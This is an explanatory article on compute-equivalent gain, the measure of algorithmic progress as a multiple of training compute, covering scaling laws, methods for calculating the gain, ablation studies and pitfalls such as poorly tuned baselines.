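# Compute-equivalent gain: measuring algorithmic progress in units of training compute

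## Why improvements in training are measured in compute

A compute-equivalent gain measures an improvement in how AI models learn. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same performance without the improvement. Researchers apply it to new network designs, better training data and better training procedures. Forecasters use it to work out how much of the progress in AI comes from better methods and how much from bigger computers.

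The field needs a common measure of progress because its results come in units that can't be converted into one another. Suppose one paper lowers a language model's prediction error from 3.00 to 2.93, a second adds five points on a mathematics test, and a third trains the same model in half the time. Nobody can rank the three from these figures. Even within a single unit, equal steps can differ greatly in value. Hernandez and Brown (2020) remark in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Both steps add five points, but the first reduces the number of errors by a factor of about 500, while the second removes fewer than half of them.

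The proposed solution is to measure how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose that training the first paper's model took 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and that the old design needs 2 × 10²⁰ to reach the same error of 2.93. The new design then improved the model as much as doubling the compute would have, so its compute-equivalent gain is 2. If the old method needs three times the compute to improve by the same five points in mathematics, the second paper has a gain of 3, at least on that test. For the third paper, the gain is 2 if the new procedure halves the number of operations. If the procedure saves time only by keeping the chips busier, the number of operations is unchanged and the gain is 1, which means no improvement on this measure.

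Counting the operations used in training isolates the gains that come from better methods. The dollar cost of training also falls when chips improve, when cloud providers compete and when engineers use their hardware better. Hernandez and Brown give an example from image recognition. In a public contest, the cost of training a network to a set accuracy fell from \$2,323 to \$12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed for that accuracy fell by a factor of about 10 over four years. However, the count leaves out the failed trials and searches that came before the final training run.

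### Compute, loss and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (Hardware makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second; here a FLOP is always a count.) For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

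$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments of the training text). The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, another 4N. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

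The prediction error in the example above is the loss. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because most sentences could continue in several reasonable ways. The part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove on a given dataset is called the irreducible loss. Benchmarks measure something closer to what users want. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of correct answers.

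A scaling curve shows how performance changes with training compute for one algorithm, meaning the whole training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models across a wide range of sizes and found that the loss follows a power law in compute, with a fitted exponent of about −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a reduction of a little over 3%. The same power law can convert a reduction in loss into a compute-equivalent gain. For example, a method that lowers the loss by 10% is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. Because the curve is so flat, small measurement errors have a large effect on this conversion, and a 1% error in the loss changes the estimated gain by about 20%.

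That first fit had no floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one and split the rest of the loss in two:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size and the third the penalty for limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, so the two penalties pull against each other. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and dividing the budget at that point is compute-optimal training. Putting the optimal N and D back into the formula gives

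$$L(C) = E + \frac{k}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

with k another constant. This is a power law again, now sitting on a floor. The number γ is the scaling exponent. If one subtracts E and puts both axes on logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −γ.

Researchers have disagreed about how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most new compute to make the model larger. With ten times the budget, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, estimated the best split in three ways, and concluded each time that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)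 attributes the near-constant ratio to α and β being almost equal in practice.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. Almost all of the improvement came from dividing the compute differently between parameters and tokens. Anyone who compares a new method with an old model that divided its compute poorly will therefore credit the method with gains that came from correcting the division.

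Developers now often depart from the optimum in the opposite direction, and do so deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Training such a model takes more compute than the minimum needed to reach the same loss.

These curves are empirical fits and may not hold outside the range they were fitted to. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a power law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened.

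Measurements of progress often involve two network designs, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard for language before 2017, processes text one token at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. The Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models, computes for each token a weighted combination of the tokens before it, and during training it does this for all positions at once. Researchers measure what one component of a design contributes by running an ablation, in which they remove or replace that component and train the network again. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with a small Transformer, changing one component at a time and recording how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss.

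### From solvers to neural networks

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by how much computation they need to produce the same output. Every correct sorting program returns the same sorted list, so the better program is the one that takes fewer steps. To sort n items, a simple method takes on the order of n² steps and a good one n log n. If we ignore constant factors, the simple method takes about 100 times as many steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as many for a million.

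Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected such comparisons from fields including chess, the factoring of large numbers and physics simulation, and found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Her evidence on physics simulations was already in "effective gigaflops", which combine the effects of hardware and software in a single figure. She advised treating many of her estimates as optimistic, since fields with fast progress attract attention and good records. She also noted that whether progress seems to speed up or slow down depends on the measure. If a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its playing strength on the usual rating scale rises linearly.

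The cleanest of her cases was mixed-integer programming, the search for the best plan under linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling. Old versions of commercial solvers survive, so researchers can compare them with new versions on the same machine. Some of these solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, repeated the comparison over two decades. They estimated that better hardware made solving about 20 times faster and better algorithms about 50 times faster, for a total speed-up of about 1,000 times. For linear programming, the simpler problem in which no quantity has to be a whole number, algorithms gave a speed-up of about nine times, and the total was about 180 times.

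Those averages hide a difficulty that also arises with neural networks. In one benchmark set, Koch and colleagues found 149 problems that new solvers could handle but none of the old ones could finish within 24 hours, so the speed-up on these problems has no definite value. They point out that one can get any average one likes by including more such problems and giving the old solvers a longer time limit.

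The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, examined 113 families of algorithms, each family solving one underlying problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that previously hopeless problems became feasible. For inputs of a thousand items, 18% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and for inputs of a billion, 43% had. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the same discoveries give a 15-fold gain on a hundred items and a gain of about 4 million-fold on a hundred million, so nobody in that field expects a single figure for how much better a new algorithm is.

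The method had to be adapted for neural networks, because their answers are approximate and their tasks have no agreed measure of size. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, instead chose a fixed level of performance and measured the compute needed to reach it. They reported that matching a landmark 2012 image classifier took 44 times less compute by 2019. OpenAI's summary of the work compared compute to money when prices change, since a unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012 and amounts from different years must be adjusted before they are compared. The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), in which Davidson, Denain and colleagues wanted to compare very different techniques, such as teaching a model to use a calculator and prompting it to reason step by step. They used the term for the extra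 training compute that would have produced the same improvement as a given technique.

### One unit for hardware and methods

"Compute multiplier" and "efficiency gain" usually mean the same factor as compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain relative to a stated earlier algorithm. For example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a method five times as efficient as some 2020 method has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms, and the figure is meaningless without that reference to 2020. Gundlach and colleagues distinguish the CEG function, which gives the gain at every amount of training compute, from the CEG multiplier, which is the function's value at one chosen amount.

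The growth of these gains over time is commonly called "algorithmic progress", though in this literature the term usually covers everything that more training compute does not explain, including better data. For that reason, an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the older name "a bit of a misnomer" and prefers "software progress".

Forecasters like effective compute because it measures growth in compute and improvements in algorithms in one unit, so they can extrapolate one trend instead of two. If laboratories use four times as much compute as a year ago and their methods are three times as efficient, effective compute has grown twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, the two contributions add. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines growth in training compute of about 4.5 times a year with better algorithms and estimates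 that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year.

A compute-equivalent gain is the distance between two scaling curves. When both are plotted with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the gain is how far to the left the new curve reaches a given level of performance. If the curves are parallel, the distance is the same everywhere, and a single multiplier describes the improvement completely. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so a multiplier from a small experiment will understate the method's benefit in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found such a widening gap between the LSTM and the Transformer, but no sign of one for most of the smaller changes they tested.

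A single multiplier is a fair summary only if the two methods' curves are parallel, the old method was tuned as carefully as the new one, the reference algorithm stays fixed, and the measure of performance reflects what people want from the model. If nobody has trained the old method at the scale in question, as is usual at the frontier, its curve must also hold well beyond the last experiment.

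## How a compute-equivalent gain is defined and calculated

Davidson and colleagues calculate the gain in four steps. The first is to train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance, p. The second is to train another model by the new method, also with C, and record its performance, p\*. The third is to estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to reach p\*. The fourth is to divide C′ by C, which gives the gain. In the earlier example of a loss that falls from 3.00 to 2.93, C is 10²⁰ FLOP and C′ is 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the gain is 2.

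The first measurement, p, gives one known point on the old method's scaling curve but doesn't appear in the ratio. The third step follows that curve to p\*. This step is the difficult one because usually nobody has run the old method with enough compute to get there. A researcher can either train the old method with increasing compute until it reaches p\*, or fit a curve to existing runs and read C′ off it.

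Davidson and colleagues also require compute-optimal training, so that C is the least compute that gives performance p. If both methods waste the same share of their compute, the waste largely cancels in the ratio. If only the older method wastes compute, as with Gopher, whose compute was poorly divided between parameters and tokens, C′ is too high. The gain also depends on which family of older models is used for comparison, since a different family would have a different curve and C′.

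Rescaling the score leaves the gain unchanged. The old method catches up at the same C′ whether one reports accuracy, error rate or the logarithm of either. The gain can still differ between benchmarks. Extra training compute helps on most tasks, while a technique such as calculator use helps on a few, so Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth as much overall as five times the compute.

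Gundlach and colleagues instead ask how much compute the new method saves. For an old algorithm A and a new algorithm A′, they define the CEG function f so that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C, at every C where such a match exists. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) also consider compute savings in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a statistical study of more than 200 language model evaluations. They call an algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark result with half the compute.

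The two definitions require different experiments. To find C′, one has to train the old method with more compute than the new one used. If a run with the new method took 10²⁶ FLOP and the gain is 10, the old method would need 10²⁷ FLOP. Finding the saving only requires training the new method with less compute than the old one has already used.

### Converting a drop in loss into compute

Suppose that the old and new methods have scaling curves with the same floor and the same exponent:

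$$L_{\text{old}}(C) = E + A_0\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(C) = E + A_1\,C^{-\alpha}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which belongs to the dataset and should therefore be the same for both. The old method catches up at the compute C′ for which L_old(C′) = L_new(C). E drops out, leaving A₀C′^(−α) = A₁C^(−α), and so

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

C no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the gain is the same at every compute budget. Solving for the compute saving instead gives the same expression. A single measurement, at any performance level that both methods reach, is therefore enough to find the gain.

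Because the exponent 1/α is large, the gain is sensitive to small changes in A₁/A₀, the share of the reducible loss that remains after the improvement. If the new method cuts the reducible loss by 5%, the share is 0.95 and the gain is (1/0.95)^(1/α). The table gives the gain for three cuts and three exponents.

| Cut in reducible loss | Gain at α = 0.15 | Gain at α = 0.09 | Gain at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
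| 1% | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

All three exponents are close to published values. The Chinchilla fit by Hoffmann and colleagues implies about 0.15, and Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 for a small modern Transformer. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.05, although they fitted the whole loss without a floor. So the same 5% can be equivalent to 1.4 times as much compute or almost three times as much, depending on the curve.

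The floor also affects the gain. With the floor of 1.9 and exponent of 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues, the same drop from 3.00 to 2.93 reduces the reducible loss from 1.10 to 1.03, and the gain is (1.10/1.03)^(1/0.093), or about 2.0. With the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 and exponent of 0.154, the drop gives a gain of only about 1.4. Neither pair of constants is wrong, since they describe different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens. The conversion is valid only with the curve of the baseline used in the comparison.

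Even on a single curve, equal drops in loss correspond to different compute gains. On the first of those two curves, a drop of 0.07 from 3.00 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.0, while the same drop from 2.50 is equivalent to multiplying it by 3.8, because it removes a larger share of the remaining reducible loss. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a compute ratio instead of a difference in loss for this reason. The researchers record the baseline's loss during training, fit a power law to loss against training steps, and invert the fit to convert any loss into a number of baseline steps. They then divide the number of steps for the variant's loss by the number for the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the variant has reached the baseline's final loss.

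Reading the baseline's progress from a single run is convenient but can overstate the gain. Developers often lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards the end of a run, and this reduces the loss. A model halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model from a run planned to end at that point. Using mid-run results for the old method overestimates the compute it needs to reach a given loss, which makes the gain too large.

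When should one expect parallel curves at all? One sufficient condition follows from the formula in which model size and data each have their own penalty. Suppose that a new method makes every parameter worth a of the old ones and every token worth b. The loss becomes

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(aN)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(bD)^{\beta}}$$

where α and β are now the separate exponents for parameters and data. Write N′ for aN and D′ for bD. In these effective quantities the loss has its old form, while the budget, 6N′D′, equals ab times the real compute. The new method with C therefore does as well as the old one with abC, and the gain is ab at every scale. Text that teaches twice as much per token has a gain of 2, provided the developer divides the budget anew, with a larger model and fewer tokens. Ho and colleagues build their main model this way, letting the effective parameters and effective data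 grow by a constant percentage each year. That the curves stay parallel is an assumption of the model, and variants in which the exponents change fitted their data almost as well.

### When the curves are not parallel

Now let the exponents differ, with α₀ for the old algorithm and α₁ for the new one. The CEG function is the f that solves

$$A_0\,C^{-\alpha_0} = A_1\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\alpha_1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(C) = \left(\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha_1} C^{\,1-\alpha_0/\alpha_1}$$

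The saving is a power of compute. If the new curve is steeper, α₁ exceeds α₀, the power is positive and the saving grows with scale. With equal exponents the power is zero and the constant from before comes back. The four-step definition leads to a different function, here written g:

$$g(C) = \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{A_0}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha_0} C^{\,\alpha_1/\alpha_0-1}$$

Gundlach and colleagues published constants for both of their designs, which they fitted to small training runs. The reducible loss is 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, with a floor of 1.9 in both cases. (The larger coefficient doesn't make the Transformer worse. It is the value that the curve would have at a budget of one FLOP, where nobody trains anything.) Putting these constants into the two formulas gives

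$$f(C) \approx 2.4\times10^{-4}\;C^{0.280}, \qquad g(C) \approx 9.4\times10^{-6}\;C^{0.388}$$

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, f is about 14 and g about 37. The table shows where the two numbers come from.

| Which design has 10¹⁷ FLOP | Reducible loss to match | LSTM compute | Transformer compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| Transformer | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 37 |

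Both rows measure the horizontal distance between the same two curves, but at different heights. An LSTM with 10¹⁷ FLOP reaches a reducible loss of 2.88, where the curves are a factor of 14 apart. A Transformer with the same budget reaches 2.26, where they are further apart. Davidson and colleagues regard the compute saved as an equally valid definition, and point out that the two values differ whenever the gain varies with scale.

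For power laws with a common floor, g is f raised to the power α₁/α₀. That power is about 1.39 with these exponents, so the gap between the two numbers widens as the gains grow. When the saving reaches 100, at about 10²⁰ FLOP for the LSTM, the four-step gain for the same budget is about 600. The saving suits someone who wants the old result for less money, and the four-step gain someone who has a fixed budget and wants to know what the better design is worth in extra compute. If a paper reports "the gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP" without specifying which algorithm uses that compute, the reader can't tell whether the gain is 14 or 37.

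The second number also requires more extrapolation. The largest LSTM used in the fit had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is well beyond anything the experimenters trained. The 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP in the first row is only slightly below 10¹⁶, where the fits begin.

Neither figure is very precise. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 at reducible losses of 3.4 and 2.5, whereas the rounded constants above give 6.8 and 25. Rounding is enough to explain the gap. Any exponent between 0.0665 and 0.0675 rounds to 0.067, and with everything else fixed, f at 10¹⁷ FLOP would be 17 if the LSTM's true exponent were at one end of that range and 11 if it were at the other. The difference is this large because the coefficient sets the curve's value at one FLOP, so a small change in slope adds up over seventeen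 orders of magnitude. A fresh fit would adjust the coefficient along with the exponent and keep the curve close to the measured points.

Multiplying gains also requires care when they vary with scale. Suppose version 2 of a recipe needs half as much compute as version 1 to reach a loss of 3.0, and version 3 needs a third as much as version 2 to reach that loss. Version 3 then needs exactly a sixth as much as version 1. If the second comparison was made at a loss of 2.5 instead, version 3's gain over version 1 may not be 6 at either loss, unless both gains are constant. Multiplying is even riskier when two changes were tested separately against the same baseline, because their effects may overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect such overlap among techniques that improve the same task, and expect their combined gain to be well below the product.

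According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if one somehow knew in advance that a gain was constant across scales, testing at one scale would be enough to measure it. Otherwise, one has to test at many scales to find how the gain varies with scale.

### Where the ratio breaks down

If the old method levels off before it reaches p\*, C′ doesn't exist, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the CEG function as undefined at that level of performance. Further improvement can take far more compute well before a method reaches its loss floor. On a curve with an exponent of 0.1, halving the remaining reducible loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the compute. If a new method has a lower floor than the old one, the gain rises without limit as the new method's loss approaches the old floor, even though the model may be improving only slightly.

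Benchmark scores level off for other reasons too. No amount of pretraining lets a bare language model open a web page, so a system that can browse has no finite gain on a task that requires browsing. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very high gain can mean that more compute does little for the baseline, and that the technique may not be especially good. For such tasks, they suggest comparing one browsing system with another.

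*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* leaves the loss floor out of its fit so that every positive loss corresponds to a finite number of steps. This is reasonable for variants whose final loss is close to the baseline's. But if the real curve has a floor, the fitted curve falls too fast beyond the data. The fit then underestimates C′ for a much better model, and it gives a finite C′ even if the baseline would never reach that model's loss.

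The inversion also works only if performance improves with compute. Davidson and colleagues based one estimate on two models, with 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger one did worse on a set of algebra questions. Inverting that downward slope gave a gain of 0.05 for prompting the model to reason step by step. They rightly call the estimate meaningless, since the same prompting raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

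A gain below 1 means that the old method would have needed less compute than the new one to do as well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports two such cases, measured with a language model of about 50 million parameters. The researchers trained each version for 50,000 steps and used the baseline's final loss as the target. If a version reached the target, its gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed. If it did not, its gain is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach that version's lowest loss, divided by the number the version itself needed. Two variants of the Transformer's attention mechanism that save memory or computation had gains of 0.67 and 0.52, so the baseline needed only about half as many steps as the worse of them to reach the same loss.

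This second method gives a value where the first would give none, but it measures the gap at a higher loss than the one used for the other rows in the table. Sanderson and colleagues also report gains of 0.93 and 0.96 for the two variants in a model about twice as large. These figures are hard to reconcile with the stated definition, which would make both gains at least 1 because both variants reached a lower loss than the larger baseline ever did.

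If a new method is worse at small scale but has the steeper curve, the curves cross, and f passes through 1 at the crossing. The fitted LSTM and Transformer curves cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP. This is a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so the crossing is an extrapolation from the formula and weak evidence about real LSTMs. If a crossing fell inside the tested range, anyone who tested the new method only below it would reject a method that is better at larger scale.

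Often there are too few published models to fit a curve. Davidson and colleagues then look for a smaller model with the technique that outperforms a larger model without it. If the larger model used 26 times as much compute, the old method would need more than 26 times the compute to match the smaller model, so the gain exceeds 26. If the model without the technique performs better, the same reasoning gives an upper bound. With results at two or more scales, one can interpolate. In one case, increasing compute about 200 times had added 20 percentage points of accuracy, and a new technique added 8. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, those 8 points are equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

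This lower bound holds only if the larger model made good use of its compute. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with it inflated their estimate for step-by-step reasoning. They also generally keep the highest ratio among all suitable pairs of models on a benchmark. This gives the tightest available bound if the gain is constant and the measurements are exact, but if scores are noisy or the gain changes with scale, the highest ratio tends to come from a lucky pair or a favourable scale.

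### Intrinsic performance

A closely related measure comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. This kind of training generally has no smoothly falling loss to plot, and the usual score, the average reward per game, can rise unevenly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a simple shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. A player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

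They solve this by using compute itself as the score. They take a family of models of different sizes, all trained in the same way, and define the intrinsic performance of any player as the least compute that a model in the family needs to reach the same average reward. In the four-step definition, C′ is the intrinsic performance of the improved model, measured against a family of models trained with the old method. Dividing C′ by the compute used to train the improved model gives the compute-equivalent gain.

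Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance follows nearly the same formula as a language model's loss, with the number of interactions with the game replacing the number of tokens. They used the formula to calculate the best model size for a given compute budget. This size grew as compute to the power 0.40 to 0.65 in a set of simple video games and to the power 0.76 in a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. They consider these exponents uncertain, partly because they took snapshots from long runs, when separate runs for each budget might have been necessary.

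Intrinsic performance cannot show how much better a model becomes with more compute. For the best models in the family, the score equals the compute by definition, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line regardless of how performance in the game changes. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) makes this criticism but grants that the measure helps divide a budget between model size and training. The study instead uses a variant of the Elo rating from chess and finds that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This allowed the researchers to predict performance at up to a hundred times the compute.

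A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means that the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one. The size of the improvement in loss depends on the slope of the scaling curve. Five times the compute removes about 14% of the reducible loss if the scaling exponent is 0.093, but about 8% if it is 0.05.

### What a single multiplier assumes

A compute-equivalent gain can be given as a single multiplier, with no compute scale attached, only if several conditions hold. The reference algorithm must be fixed, and the baseline curve must hold beyond the last experiment. The two methods' scaling curves must have the same exponent and the same floor, and both methods must have equally good settings and divide compute equally well at every budget compared. The performance measure must also still respond to compute at the performance level in question.

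## Measuring one change at a time in small experiments

Ablations, which change one component at a time, are the most direct way to measure a compute-equivalent gain. Researchers run them on small models because nobody can afford to repeat a frontier training run for every component. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

An ablation starts with a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues used a small modern Transformer trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and tuned it by searching for the settings that gave the lowest loss. The learning rate is usually the most important setting. They tried three values of it, each about 1.8 times the one before, and searched further if the default value did not give the lowest loss. They then replaced one component with an older one and tuned the modified model in the same way. Finally, they divided the compute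 the modified model needed to reach a common loss by the compute the baseline needed.

The common loss has to be one that even the worst version can reach, which was 5.3 in these experiments. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens, and a Transformer reaches that loss with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Careful experimenters also repeat each run with several seeds. A seed is a number that sets a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different losses. On a curve with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, a chance difference of 0.01 at a loss of 3.00 looks like a 10% gain. Gundlach and colleagues describe no repeats with different seeds, so chance may account for part of the smallest gains in their list.

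| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block instead of after it | Keeps the signals between layers in a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | Turns the gradient into changes to the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Supplies the non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17 |
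| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | Simplifies the normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules | Raises and lowers the learning rate during the run | under 1.05 |
| AdamW instead of Adam | Changes how the parameters shrink during training | about 1 |

None of these gains reaches 2. Other researchers have found different values for the same components. For rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues estimated 1.7, while an earlier comparison by Biderman and colleagues found 1.1 to 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on the length of the training passages, and theirs were only 128 tokens long.

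### Why separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer by reversing four of the changes at once: the activation function, the position encoding, the normalisation and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro version, but the measured gain was 1.33. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the product of the gains from the separate steps was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so almost all of the second discrepancy comes from the same four changes.

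They explain the discrepancy with an analogy. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping the old parts back in one at a time would therefore overestimate what each new part had contributed. An optimizer's benefit similarly depends on the architecture it is used with. Adam makes Transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

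The direction of the error depends on how the experimenter isolates the changes. Suppose an old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach some loss and a new recipe, with changes A and B, needs 50, so the true gain is 2.

| How A and B interact | Compute with only one of them | Product of gains from adding each to the old recipe | Product of gains from removing each from the new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
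| They do the same job | 55 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| They need each other | 95 | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a modern model and got a product that was too high, as in the second row. Their components seem to depend on one another, so removing one also reduces the benefit of the others, and the product counts that shared benefit more than once. The overlap that Davidson and colleagues suspected belongs in the first row, where adding each technique separately to a common baseline makes the product too high.

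The size of the discrepancy is less certain than its direction. The separate gains come from individual training runs, while the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling curves. Those fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about ten times the compute at which a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3, so the 1.33 depends on extending the curves below their data. Using individual training curves instead, Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of 2.7 for the four changes together, which makes the predicted 3.55 only about 30% too high.

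One can't multiply the gains in a list of published improvements to get their combined gain. Ten changes with a gain of 1.3 each would give a product of almost 14, but their actual combined gain is unknown until someone trains a model with all ten. In their reconstruction of past progress, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the separate gains until their product matches the jointly measured gain, keeping each component's share of the total the same on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the gain for rotary encoding from 1.44 to about 1.09.

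The gains do multiply if the experimenter measures each change against the version just before it at the same loss, but each change's gain then depends on the order in which the changes are added. In the example where A and B do the same job, whichever is added first has a gain of 1.8 and the other has a gain of 1.1.

### How a badly tuned baseline creates a gain

Let w be the factor by which poor settings raise the compute a method needs. A perfectly tuned method has a w of 1. If G is the true gain, the experiment measures

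$$G_{\text{measured}} = G \times \frac{w_{\text{old}}}{w_{\text{new}}}$$

If a well-tuned new method is 10% more efficient than an old one, but the old one runs with poor settings that double the compute it needs, the measured gain is 2.2 instead of 1.1. The risk of this error is greatest when researchers spend weeks tuning their own method and copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper.

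Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, showed that poorly tuned baselines had inflated the speedups reported for new optimizers. Several papers had claimed that a new optimizer trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Many of these papers took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues trained a model of about 100 million parameters with that recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW itself up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW.

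They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Training data ranged from one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through all the settings until no change helped. This search required too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they fitted formulas to the best settings at the smaller sizes and extrapolated.

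In one of their searches, a longer warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises) and smaller batches of data lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That drop is worth 15 to 30% in compute under the two sets of constants used earlier to convert losses, which is about as much as many of the new optimizers gained.

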